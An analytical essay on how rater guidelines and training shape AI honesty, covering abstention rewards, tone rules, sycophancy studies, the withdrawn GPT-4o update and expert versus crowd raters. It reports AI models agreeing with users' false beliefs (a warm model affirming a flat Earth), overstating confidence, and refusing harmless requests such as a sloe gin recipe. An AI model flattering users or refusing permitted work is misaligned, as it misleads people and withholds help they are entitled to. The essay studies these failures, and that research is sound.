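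The same checklist also counted refusing a reasonable request as an error but allowed "a poor quality attempt". A worker could easily have read "I don't know" as a refusal and a bad guess as an attempt. A form like this could prime raters against both false claims and admissions of ignorance.

Ghafouri and colleagues recommend replacing abstract words like "honest" with concrete criteria and examples, and splitting "high quality" into parts such as accurate, complete and clearly written. This would probably make ratings more consistent. But "I don't know" would still score low on completeness, despite being accurate and clear, so the guidelines would need a separate criterion for expressing doubt.

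*MetaFaith* (2025) gives raters unusual instructions. Raters must choose which of two versions of an assistant better conveys its own certainty, and ignore whether the answers are correct. They see three answers from each version to the same question. If an assistant names three different cities and says "definitely" each time, it is overstating its certainty, and a rater can see this without knowing the right city. The method requires more reading, but it lets ordinary raters judge whether an assistant's stated confidence matches its actual certainty, which a single answer can't show.

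### Can an assistant admit too much doubt?

A guideline that rewards doubt can also go wrong, because an assistant that answers "I don't know" to everything never states a falsehood. With a confidence threshold of t = 0.9, a wrong answer loses 9 points, so an assistant should say "I don't know" even when it is 85% sure. That may be right for a question about the dose of a medicine, but it would be irritating in a pub quiz.

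Raters are often right to mark down refusals. When Hosking and colleagues asked Llama 2 how to make sloe gin, with no hidden instruction, it warned that this might be illegal in some places, advised against trying it without proper knowledge and equipment, and gave no recipe. Lack of knowledge doesn't explain the refusal, because the model started listing the ingredients when given the assertive instruction. The cautious instruction also raised the share of refusals across all the models from 3.5% to 24%. Much of what raters punished was therefore probably needless caution, so the heavy weight they gave to refusals is only weak evidence that they punish honest doubt.

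Guidelines could separate these cases. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) uses a model judge to sort replies into those that answer, those that call the question unanswerable, and those that abstain in some other way. Human raters could use similar categories, with another for replies in which the assistant declines a question it could have answered.

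Needless hedging also leads users to make worse choices. Zhou and colleagues had people play a trivia game in which they could either rely on an AI's answer or look it up. When the AI expressed doubt about wrong answers and certainty about right ones, players made the right choice 97% of the time. In another version, the AI hedged on five correct answers in the first 20 rounds, and players' accuracy in the miscalibrated rounds fell to 66%. When it was instead confident about five wrong answers, accuracy fell to 76%.

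So underconfidence did more damage at first, but players recovered from it. Once the AI's expressions of doubt became reliable, accuracy rose to 98% in the underconfident version and only 86% in the overconfident one. Each version had just 25 players answering questions about obscure capitals, so the exact figures matter less than the difference in recovery.

Players also relied on plain statements about 90% of the time, as often as they relied on expressions of certainty. An assistant that leaves out a hedge is therefore making a claim about its confidence, whether or not the guideline's author saw it that way.

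Hedges are useful when they mark the answers that are likely to be wrong. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) reports an experiment in which attaching hedges only to an AI's wrong answers reduced people's acceptance of those answers from 59% to 34%. When the hedges were instead placed according to the AI's own uncertainty, they appeared on 29 wrong answers and 13 right ones, and the effect on acceptance was no longer statistically significant. A guideline that rewards hedging in general would teach an assistant to use hedging phrases but not when to use them.

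### Rewarding calibrated confidence

Since 2025, several teams have tried to train that skill by including a penalty for mistakes in the reward. TruthRL gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a mistake, so in theory the model should answer when it is more than 50% sure. Another method, Reinforced Hesitation, trains a separate model for each size of penalty. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes both and proposes RLEC, which gives fine control over the confidence target. It reports that RLEC largely preserves a model's general abilities and is competitive with other methods on calibration.

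These thresholds describe an ideal model. A real one may not learn the best policy, and when it is 75% sure, it may not be right 75% of the time. Training can also stall if a model starts answering "I don't know" to everything, because all its answers then get the same reward and the algorithm has no basis for favouring any of them. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) proposes a way to repair this collapse when training penalises errors. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) reports that when other researchers varied the reward for abstaining, the model didn't explore enough on open-ended tasks.

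Kalai and colleagues' 2026 version tests the simpler approach of telling a model the scoring rule in the prompt. They gave four leading models from late 2025 a set of 4,326 factual questions. They also tried a basic safeguard in which the model answers twice and abstains if the answers are inconsistent. The table gives average scores without and with the safeguard.

| Model | Rule not stated, no penalty | Rule stated, 1-point penalty |
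|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The safeguard reduced mistakes but lowered every model's score under ordinary scoring, so a developer choosing models by accuracy alone would have dropped it. It raised every model's score when the scoring included a stated penalty.

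The models abstained more when the stated stakes were higher, but not nearly enough. At penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have done better by answering "I don't know" to every question. These models didn't follow the stated priority well even when it was given as an exact number. Human raters may behave differently, but a company guideline that says "accuracy matters most" gives them a much less precise instruction.

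Users rarely say how sure an assistant should be before it answers an ordinary question, so a developer still has to set that threshold. The right threshold depends on the stakes. Kalai and colleagues note that inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing an elevator's capacity. A guideline could set different thresholds for different subjects, much as OpenAI's 2022 instructions made an exception for high-stakes domains.

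These rewards also require questions with checkable answers. For such questions, TruthRL can bypass human raters and their dislike of hedging by using a model to verify correctness. It would not help the café owner whose budget leaves out rent, because the assistant could be rightly confident in every sentence it wrote.

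## Do rules on tone discourage disagreeing with users?

Assistants also need to be candid when the user is wrong, but a tone rule meant to stop them from lecturing people could stop them from correcting people. Google's rules for raters on Project Mint, which Business Insider reported on in July 2025, define "preachy" partly as urging users to change their point of view. They also list phrases for raters to mark down.

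### Is a correction preachy?

Suppose a rater is comparing two replies to a user who wrote, "The flu jab gave me flu last winter, so I'm skipping it. Help me write a text telling my sister to skip hers too." Both replies disagree with the user.

Suppose a user says the flu vaccine gave them flu. One reply explains the mistake: "The injected vaccine can't give you flu, because it contains no live virus. It can cause a sore arm and a mild temperature, or you may have caught something else that week." Another lectures the user: "That's a myth, and repeating it puts vulnerable people at risk. We all have a responsibility to protect each other, so I'd urge you to reconsider."

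The rule correctly marks down the lecture, and the user loses nothing because the lecture never explains why the belief is false. Whether the explanation is also marked down depends on what the rater considers a "point of view". A third reply, which writes the text to the sister without comment, avoids a lower rating under either interpretation.

| Reply | If "point of view" means values and opinions | If it includes factual beliefs |
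|---|---|---|
| Explains why the jab can't cause flu | Not preachy | Preachy |
| Calls the belief a myth and urges the user to reconsider | Preachy | Preachy |
| Writes the text without comment | Not preachy | Not preachy |

Under the broader reading, the only reply that avoids a penalty for tone is the one that writes the text without comment, which helps spread the mistake. A rater would presumably score accuracy too, and that might outweigh the tone penalty. But this reply may contain no false statement of its own, so a rater who checks only what the assistant asserts could miss the problem.

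Even the narrower reading causes trouble when good advice involves urging. If the sister has asthma, a sensible reply might add "I'd encourage her to have it." A sensible reply to the café owner whose budget leaves out rent might be "Don't sign the lease until you've redone the numbers." Both replies are useful because they try to change the user's mind about what to do.

A list of phrases is easier to apply than a definition, so raters will probably agree with each other more often. But the same words can introduce a sermon or a warning. If a list included "it's important to remember", raters would mark down both "It's important to remember that we're all different" and "It's important to remember that this drug interacts with grapefruit." An assistant could also learn to avoid the phrase and keep preaching in other words.

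### Do raters reward agreement anyway?

A tone rule would matter less if raters were otherwise keen on being corrected. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, examined 15,000 comparisons from the helpfulness part of Anthropic's 2022 data. They had GPT-4 compare the two answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to the user's stated views. They then estimated how much each feature affected the rater's choice, using a Bayesian logistic regression:

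P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)

Each φ is 1 if answer A has more of the feature, −1 if B does, and 0 if they don't differ. Each α is the weight that raters seem to give that feature. The "Bayesian" part is a starting assumption that most weights are near zero and equally likely to be positive or negative, which the data can override.

The regression predicted 71.3% of raters' choices in comparisons not used to fit it. A reward model with 52 billion parameters, trained on the same data, predicted about 72%, so the 23 features work about as well as a far more complicated model.

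Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently one of the strongest predictors of which answer raters preferred, though not always the strongest. Raters were also more likely to prefer truthful answers. Rewarding both qualities is harmless unless the user is wrong, when an answer can't both match the user's beliefs and be truthful.

No single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. But a 56:44 preference gives a reward gap of 0.24, which would turn an even split between two answers into 92:8 in the idealised version of RLHF with β = 0.1.

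Some of this effect may not be sycophancy. An assistant that gives vegetarian recipes to a user who mentions being vegetarian is matching that user's preferences, and raters should reward it. The results also depend on GPT-4's reading of each answer, because GPT-4 assigned the features.

Anthropic had asked these crowd workers to reward honesty, so raters can evidently favour agreement even when their guidelines mention honesty. A rule against preachiness could strengthen that preference.

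### Short corrections do badly

Sharma and colleagues also collected 266 misconceptions and wrote three kinds of reply to each. One only corrected the user, one corrected the user and explained why, and a sycophantic one agreed convincingly with the mistake. The reward model Anthropic used to train Claude 2 scored the sycophantic reply higher than the bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored the explained correction higher than the sycophantic reply, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored the sycophantic reply higher 45% of the time.

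The comparison with bare corrections was uneven. People wrote those corrections without further detail, while Sharma and colleagues used an earlier reward model to select the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts at each sycophantic reply. The 95% figure therefore partly measures how much a reward model's scores favor polished writing.

Crowd workers compared only the explained corrections with the sycophantic replies. Five workers judged each pair, and they couldn't look anything up. They tended to prefer the corrections, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. None of them had written the prompts or was known to hold the mistaken belief, so personal pride doesn't explain why they sometimes chose the sycophantic reply. They seem to have had trouble telling good arguments from bad ones.

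Tone rules could therefore discourage disagreement even if no one marks it down directly. If writers or raters respond to a rule against preaching by cutting the explanation and keeping only a short "Actually, that's not right", the correction will lose to a fluent reply that agrees. Under a better rule, they would cut the moral advice and keep the reasons for the correction.

### When does a small bias grow?

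Rater bias reaches users only if it persists through the reward model and RLHF. Shapira and colleagues proved that when optimisation is weak, whether sycophancy rises depends on the average log odds that raters prefer an agreeing answer to a correcting one. Raters' choices between two agreeing answers, or between two corrections, don't count because they cannot create a gap between agreeing and correcting answers.

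Under stronger optimisation the condition changes. For a prompt that contains a mistake, let s be the share of the starting model's answers that agree with it. Let M be the average of exp(r/β) over a group of answers, where r is the reward and β the cost of drifting from the starting model. After training, the share that agrees is

s × M(agree) / [s × M(agree) + (1 − s) × M(correct)]

Sycophancy therefore rises exactly when M(agree) is larger than M(correct). When β is small, a few answers with very high rewards can dominate the average because of the exponential.

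For example, suppose half the starting model's answers agree with the user about the flu jab. Every correction has a reward of 0. Nine in ten of the agreeing answers have a reward of −0.2, so raters prefer a correction to them 55% of the time. The remaining tenth are charming and well written, with a reward of 0.5, and raters prefer them to a correction 62% of the time. Overall, raters prefer the correction in 53% of comparisons.

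| Optimisation | M(agree) | M(correct) | Share that agrees after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | – | 50% |
| Weak, β = 1 | 0.90 | 1 | 47% |
| Strong, β = 0.1 | 14.96 | 1 | 94% |

The raters favoured the truth on average, but the assistant still ends up agreeing with the user almost every time. A tone rule could have this effect just by raising the rewards for the most charming agreeable answers, even if it doesn't make raters prefer agreement in general.

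Shapira and colleagues also derive a remedy, which is to subtract a penalty from the reward of any answer that agrees with a false belief. The smallest penalty that stops sycophancy from rising is

β × ln[M(agree) / M(correct)]

or zero if that is negative. In the example with β = 0.1, it comes to about 0.27. They prove that this keeps the assistant as close as possible to the one that ordinary RLHF would produce, but they did not train a model with it. It also requires software that can tell when an answer endorses a false belief, and they warn that neutrality is hard to distinguish from soft endorsement.

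They also conjecture that bias should be worst when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the replies, because people may favour answers that match their own beliefs. If so, independent raters would produce less sycophantic assistants. They did not test this, but it is relevant to the Anthropic data, in which crowd workers rated replies in their own conversations. Raters on OpenAI's Project Lily judge replies to other people's prompts.

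### Training an assistant to be warm

The evidence so far concerns preference labels, but a company can also set an assistant's tone through supervised fine-tuning, in which the assistant learns to imitate example answers. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested this method on five models, from Llama-8b to GPT-4o, in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*.

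They took 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations and had GPT-4o rewrite each one in a warmer style, with more empathy, informal language and validation. They instructed GPT-4o to preserve each reply's meaning and factual accuracy, and checked 50 of the rewrites. They then fine-tuned the five models on the warm replies and compared them with the originals on questions about general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

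| Type of question | How many more percentage points of errors the warm models made |
|---|---|
| Average, plain questions | 7.4 |
| User expresses sadness | 11.9 |
| User states a wrong belief | 11 |
| User states a wrong belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

In one example, a user who is feeling down asks whether the Earth is flat and adds that they think it is. The original model answers that the Earth is a sphere, while the warm model expresses sympathy and agrees that it is flat.

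Fine-tuning can damage a model in ways unrelated to tone, so Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style that was direct, concise and emotionally neutral. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. The warm models also did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except that Llama-8b scored lower on one. They hadn't generally forgotten facts, but they were worse at stating them in conversation.

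Ibrahim and colleagues' study comes closer than any of the rating studies to a full test of a written instruction. They varied the instruction, trained models on the results and measured the models' honesty. The instruction included a line meant to protect accuracy, but accuracy still fell. A guideline asking human annotators for the same thing ("be warm, but don't change the facts") might well fail in the same way.

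GPT-4o did the rewriting instead of human raters, and a check of 50 replies could have missed rewrites that dropped a caveat. The difference between warm and cold was also much larger than a typical guideline edit would produce. Putting the warmth instructions in a system prompt instead had a smaller and less consistent effect, so the size of the problem depends on how a developer makes the assistant warm.

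A rule against preachiness doesn't require warmth. A cold, plain correction could satisfy it, and the cold models were no less accurate for being blunt. Project Mint's rule is more worrying when combined with a demand for warmth, because raters may then want corrections to be both gentle and unobtrusive. The reply "I'm sorry you were so ill, and I can see why you blame the jab" meets both demands without saying that the jab was not the cause.

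### The GPT-4o update

Sycophancy reached users of a major assistant through an April 2025 update that OpenAI later withdrew. OpenAI trains such updates by supervised fine-tuning on ideal answers written by people or existing models, followed by reinforcement learning with several reward signals. The signals cover whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow the Model Spec, and whether users like them. The weight of each signal affects how the model behaves.

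For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

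A user who clicks thumbs-up has no guideline and is judging a reply to their own message, which Shapira and colleagues suspect is the worst arrangement for sycophancy. The primary signal seems to have worked better. If it came partly from raters with written instructions, the episode is evidence in favour of guidelines, but OpenAI's account doesn't describe the primary signal or mention any rule on tone.

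The checks before launch failed to catch the model's sycophancy. OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI launched it based on the users' response. OpenAI's public Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy, but the company had no launch test for it.

OpenAI then promised several changes:

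- It would add tests for sycophancy to the launch process.
- Problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality could block a launch, even if user tests looked good.
- Hands-on testing would count for more, and some users could volunteer to try models early.
- It would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.
- It would change how it collected and used feedback, giving more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

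The list is mostly about catching a sycophantic model before launch. It doesn't mention rewriting raters' instructions, although the Project Lily documents suggest that OpenAI later gave contractors instructions on sycophancy.

Companies also have a commercial reason to keep the tone friendly. NYU Stern's *Friend or Tool?* reports that when OpenAI launched GPT-5 with a more muted tone in August 2025, users complained so strongly that the company partly restored the previous model within 24 hours. A company that concludes from this that users want a warmer tone may write warmth into its guidelines without intending to make the assistant less honest.

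### Did preference training cause the problem?

There is now good evidence against the usual explanation, that sycophancy comes mainly from preference labels. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, examined three families of small open models whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. They gave every copy the same three tests:

- SycEval measures how often a model abandons a correct answer to a maths or medical question when the user pushes back.
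- The Perez test measures how often it sides with the user's opinions on politics, philosophy and language research. A score of 50% is neutral.
- ELEPHANT measures how often it flatters users who want advice, for example by validating their feelings, avoiding direct guidance or accepting a doubtful premise.

The table gives sycophancy scores in percent. "Base" is the model after pre-training on general text, and the final column gives scores after any later training.

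| Test | Model | Base | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| SycEval | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| SycEval | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Perez | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| Perez | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Perez | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
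| ELEPHANT | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| ELEPHANT | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| ELEPHANT | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

In all nine comparisons, the score after supervised fine-tuning was at least 92% of the score after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four, by an average of 4.2 points. The biggest later increase, 11.7 points for OLMo 3 on the Perez test, came from reinforcement learning after preference training.

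On ELEPHANT, supervised fine-tuning accounts for most of the rise in every family. On SycEval, however, fine-tuned models were less likely than base models to abandon a correct answer. On the Perez test, all three base models already leaned towards the user by more than 21 points above neutral, about half the final lean. Rater guidelines had no influence on that part of the lean unless text written under them had entered the pre-training data.

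The 92% figure also slightly overstates the case. It comes from Tülu 3 on the Perez test, where a model with no bias would score 50%, not zero. Measured from 50%, 83% of the lean present after preference training was already there after supervised fine-tuning. Preference training accounted for 7.2 of the 19.9 points that Tülu 3 had gained over its base model by the end of that stage. That is not negligible, but it was the largest effect of preference training in any of the nine comparisons.

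Yang and colleagues then looked for the source in the training data. They found a pattern in each model's internal activity that distinguished agreeing with a user from disagreeing, and measured how strongly examples from each dataset produced it. Supervised fine-tuning and preference data scored about the same on average, but the models were trained on 7 to 43 times as many fine-tuning examples as preference examples. The four highest-scoring datasets in every family were all for fine-tuning.

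This part is less convincing than the tests. A typical example from the top-scoring dataset for Tülu 3 is a maths problem about how much Mr. Johnson will spend taking three children to a swimming pool. The answer works out the cost and contains no flattery. Yang and colleagues note that high-scoring datasets tend to contain named people and cheerful words, so the measure may reflect a friendly style as well as sycophancy.

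They also found that, in all three families, the answers preferred in the preference data scored higher on this pattern than the rejected ones, which fits the bias Sharma and colleagues found. The labels can slightly favour agreement without making the model more sycophantic overall, because they also favour other qualities, including truth. Mixed results would also fit Shapira and colleagues' finding that public reward models favoured agreement on some prompts and correction on the rest.

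### What remains of the case against guidelines?

If the results of Yang and colleagues hold generally, a tone rule that affects only preference labels probably isn't the main reason that assistants flatter people. That weakens the simplest version of the worry about Project Mint. But guidelines could still encourage flattery through example answers, because companies also instruct the people who write those. A writer told not to urge users to change their point of view could produce hundreds of answers that leave mistakes uncorrected, and the model would imitate them. Ibrahim and colleagues made models noticeably less accurate with fewer than 4,000 rewritten replies and no preference labels.

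It is unclear how many example answers people still write. AI models generated a sizable portion of the fine-tuning data that Yang and colleagues studied. Those models had already been through preference training, so some of the sycophancy that appears at the fine-tuning stage could have started with raters at another company. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't trace this. As a first check, they scored one public set of human preferences and found it less sycophantic than the other data, but a single public dataset is weak evidence about the labels that a leading company collects privately.

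The results from Yang and colleagues show how much a tone rule could add at each stage, at least in models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The study didn't vary any guidelines, so it can't show how much such a rule actually adds.

For closed models, the evidence is thinner and mixed. Sharma and colleagues found that Claude 2 was already sycophantic when reinforcement learning began, which fits the evidence from open models. But two kinds of sycophancy increased during that stage, as Claude 2 became more likely to tailor its feedback to what the user liked and to repeat a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. Shapira and colleagues report that an RLHF-trained model was more sycophantic than the version trained only with supervised fine-tuning. OpenAI blamed the GPT-4o episode largely on reward signals, though the update changed several things at once.

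So sycophancy seems likely to start before preference training in closed models too. It is much less safe to assume that preference training adds as little sycophancy in closed models as it did in most of the open ones. A company with a stronger reward signal, a lower β or a button that lets users reward flattery could get a very different result. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI could run the same three tests on their own intermediate models and publish the scores without releasing the models or the guidelines.

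### Could a tone rule protect corrections?

A company can ask for warmth without asking raters to overlook mistakes, but it has to tell them where one ends and the other begins. Li, Barry and colleagues (2026), in *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, propose that raters call an answer sycophantic only if it meets three conditions:

1. The user expresses a belief, preference, assumption or view of themselves, openly or by implication.
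2. The answer moves towards it, for example by agreeing, by giving unearned praise or by carrying on as though it were true.
3. The move makes the answer worse as a guide to the truth, for instance because it drops a needed correction or an important alternative.

The reply that writes the text to the sister without comment meets all three conditions, although it doesn't openly agree that the jab causes flu. A reply that says "I'm sorry you were so ill" and then explains the mistake isn't sycophantic, because sympathy alone doesn't meet the third condition. The lecture isn't sycophantic either, so raters could mark it down for preaching without implying that the assistant should have kept quiet.

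Raters can also use the rule to judge candour in the café example. If the owner presents the budget as complete and the assistant praises the plan without mentioning rent, the assistant has accepted a false assumption without correcting it. A guideline could combine this with Project Mint's aim in two lines, such as "Mark down moral advice that the user didn't ask for" and "Never mark down a correction because it disagrees with the user." The second line would need examples, since raters given short rules tend to fall back on their own opinions.

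Li and colleagues tried their framework on only 48 items and describe the results as preliminary evidence that people can apply it. The third condition is the hardest to apply because it depends on what the rater knows. A rater who also thinks the jab causes flu won't notice anything missing from the text to the sister.

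## Do experts reward honesty more than crowd workers?

A doctor would notice what is missing from the text to the sister, so a company might get more honest assistants by hiring doctors and other specialists as raters. But "expert" can mean that a rater knows the subject, has training in the guideline, or has enough time to check an answer, and a rater can have any one of these advantages without the others.

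Annotators with enough time can check facts that anyone can look up, such as a boiling point. Hosking and colleagues found several times as many factual errors as their crowd workers did, presumably without being specialists in every topic. Other questions require specialist knowledge. For *Cancer-Myth* (2025), researchers collected patients' questions about cancer treatment and side effects, confirmed that a simple Google search couldn't answer them, and had three oncologists grade the replies.

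Good criteria can partly make up for raters' lack of knowledge. In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026), psychologists and psychiatrists helped write criteria for judging replies to users with symptoms of psychosis. The raters, who apparently weren't clinicians, reached substantial agreement. Their agreement shows that they understood the criteria in much the same way, but a psychiatrist might still have rejected their verdicts.

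The label "expert" can also mean little. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) tested people on whether "they" referred to one person or several. Crowd workers who said they had expertise in English scored 68.5%, those who didn't 69.0%, and local students 80.8%. The recruitment platform's category probably didn't make clear that "English language" meant linguistics. Kunilovskaya and colleagues found that research papers frequently report raters' expertise but often leave out their training and how well they agreed with each other, so readers can't judge that expertise.

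### Professional translators and crowd workers

The clearest comparison comes from machine translation, where a fluent sentence can misreport the original. Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, used news articles from WMT 2020, a translation competition, in two language pairs. For each pair they took ten sets of translations, some by people and some by machines, and collected three kinds of ratings:

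- Crowd workers scored each segment, usually a sentence, from 0 (no meaning preserved) to 6 (perfect).
- Six professional translators per language pair used the same scale.
- Six other professionals per pair marked the errors in each segment. A major error usually cost 5 points and a minor one 1.

Freitag and colleagues treated the marked errors as the truth. The table shows how some of the Chinese-to-English translations ranked out of ten.

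| Translation | Crowd workers, 0–6 | Professionals, 0–6 | Professionals, marking errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human translator A | 2nd | 1st | 1st |
| Human translator B | 7th | 2nd | 2nd |
| VolcTrans (machine) | 5th | 3rd | 3rd |
| DeepMind (machine) | 3rd | 8th | 8th |
| THUNLP (machine) | 1st | 7th | 7th |

The crowd workers' ranks make their preferences look stronger than they were, since only 0.08 points separated their first choice from their seventh. Their main failing was barely telling the translations apart. In English-to-German, their average scores for the best and worst translations differed by 0.46 points, compared with 1.84 for the professionals.

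The crowd workers also gave fifth place to a heavily reworded human translation into German, while both groups of professionals ranked it third, ahead of every machine translation. Freitag and colleagues think that crowd workers prefer literal translations because these are easier to rate.

This matters for honesty because most of the major errors were accuracy errors, such as mistranslated phrases. Counting accuracy errors alone gave almost the same ranking as counting all errors. The crowd workers therefore seem to have missed much of the difference between a translation that reads well and one that is accurate.

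Using professionals' judgments to show that professionals judge better is somewhat circular. Two separate groups of professionals, who didn't know which system had produced which translation, mostly agreed on the rankings, which makes this less of a problem. They agreed much less about individual segments, with a correlation of about 0.5. Each segment also got three ratings from professionals and only one from a crowd worker, so expertise wasn't the only difference.

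### Two groups judging the same assistant answers

In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) analysed MultiPref, a public dataset of 10,461 comparisons between answers from six AI models. Two crowd workers and two screened experts judged each comparison. Jha focused on the 2,885 comparisons in which the crowd workers agreed with each other and so did the experts. The two groups picked opposite winners in 9.2% of these. These comparisons were probably easier than most, so the overall rate of disagreement between the groups may be higher.

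Jha doesn't treat either group's ratings as correct, so the result can't show which group was better at rewarding honesty. Both groups also ranked the six models in the same order, which could suggest that the choice of raters hardly matters.

For training, the effect of experts' reversals depends on whether they follow a pattern. Suppose crowd workers prefer confident wrong answers to cautious right ones 55% of the time, and experts reverse 9.2% of all the labels, always in favour of the right answer. The share of labels favouring wrong answers then falls to 45.8%. With β = 0.1 and a model that starts out giving both answers equally often, RLHF would leave it giving the wrong answer 16% of the time instead of 88%. If the reversals went equally in both directions, they would cancel out. Jha's identical rankings show that the reversals didn't favour particular models enough to change the order,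 but the reversals could still favour a confident tone.

MultiPref could support a more direct test. *ResponseRank* (2025) notes that the dataset records raters' expertise and their separate preferences for helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness. Researchers could compare experts with crowd workers on truthfulness alone, then check the answers on which the two groups disagree.

The medical evidence is more directly relevant. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026), five physicians and ten laypeople rated answers from ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro to 30 health questions from an online forum, without knowing which model had written which answer. Physicians gave the models clearly different scores, with ChatGPT highest for accuracy and lowest for potential harm, while the laypeople rated all three about equally well.

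The ChatGPT answers that physicians rated more accurate and complete were harder for laypeople to understand. But laypeople put more trust in the Gemini answers that were rated more accurate, so they weren't simply drawn to bad answers. The two groups also rated different qualities, with physicians scoring medical accuracy and laypeople scoring ease of understanding, trustworthiness and whether they could act on the advice. The study was also a weak test of who notices falsehoods, because physicians flagged invented facts in fewer than 1% of each model's answers.

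An older experiment, *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), included more bad answers. Four physicians judged the accuracy of answers from GPT-3. Laypeople called 95% of the high-accuracy answers valid, but also 87% of the low-accuracy ones, compared with 81% of answers written by doctors. The low-accuracy group included answers that most of the physicians marked only as "maybe" accurate, so not all of them were false. Even so, laypeople's approval was a poor guide to the physicians' judgments.

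Knowledge matters in maths and programming too. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which describes how a team built reward models, reports that people without expertise couldn't easily tell which answer was better in some pairs. The team noticed this while collecting data and didn't compare experts with non-experts. Programming answers are also easier to check than medical ones, because a rater with enough time can often run the code.

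### Google's rule against skipping

TechCrunch revealed in December 2024 that Google had barred contractors at GlobalLogic from skipping unfamiliar Gemini prompts. Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers* gives both versions of the instructions. Under the old one, raters who lacked "critical expertise (e.g. coding, math)" were to skip the task. Under the new one, they were to "not skip prompts that require specialized domain knowledge" and instead "rate the parts of the prompt" they understood.

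Contractors could still skip a task if much of the information was missing, or if it contained harmful content that required a special consent form. Techzine's *Google’s Gemini terms force contractors to review AI responses* gives the example of a contractor with no scientific background who gets a niche question about cardiology. One contractor objected that skipping was supposed to "increase accuracy by giving it to someone better".

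Suppose raters compare a correct answer about a heart drug with a wrong one that reads better. Raters who know cardiology choose the correct answer 90% of the time, while the rest judge by style and choose it 40% of the time. If raters can't skip the comparison, how often the correct answer wins depends on the share of them who know cardiology.

| Raters who know cardiology | Labels favouring the correct answer | Its final share, β = 0.1 |
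|---|---|---|
| 50% | 65% | Over 99% |
| 30% | 55% | 88% |
| 20% | 50% | 50% |
| 10% | 45% | 12% |

Under the old rule, 90% of the labels would favour the correct answer in every row, provided raters recognised the limits of their knowledge. But if only 10% of the raters knew cardiology, nine in ten attempts would end in a skip, and Google would have to find more cardiologists or accept fewer labels. Under the new rule, Google gets the labels without more cardiologists, but they are less accurate. A manager is also less likely to notice the problem, because wrong labels are harder to count than skipped tasks.

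Google told Engadget that raters also give feedback on style and format, and that their ratings "do not directly impact our algorithms" but help measure how well its systems work. A spokesperson added that the new wording wouldn't necessarily affect Gemini's accuracy, because raters judge only the parts they understand.

This is a reasonable defence if raters score formatting and accuracy separately and can leave the accuracy score blank. Using the ratings only for measurement would also reduce the harm but not remove it, because a new version of Gemini with more polished mistakes could look like an improvement.

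### How often do physicians agree?

Annotators would still often disagree if they were all physicians. HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical answers, includes a large set of physicians' judgments on whether an answer met a given criterion. Agreement between physicians was 55% to 75%, according to HealthBench figures cited in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026).

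The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the 29,511 cases analyzed. Two physicians usually judged each case, so they agreed a little over three-quarters of the time. But they judged that answers met the criterion 77% of the time, so chance alone would produce about 65% agreement, and kappa is only about 0.36.

Differences in strictness between physicians explained just 2.4% of the variation in their verdicts, and differences between criteria explained 15.8%. Most of the rest depended on the particular case. Physicians disagreed on 28.0% of cases where the user's question was ambiguous or lacked context, compared with 13.2% of cases with no such uncertainty. When the medicine itself was uncertain, they disagreed on only 13.4%.

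In HealthBench, physicians disagreed on 19.2% of judgments about hedging, the lowest rate of the seven categories, compared with 30.0% for whether an assistant should seek more context. This is encouraging for anyone who wants raters to reward candour, because physicians seem at least as able to agree on when a medical answer should express doubt as on anything else in the test. However, HealthBench had no crowd workers for comparison, and these figures don't show that the judgments physicians agreed on were right.

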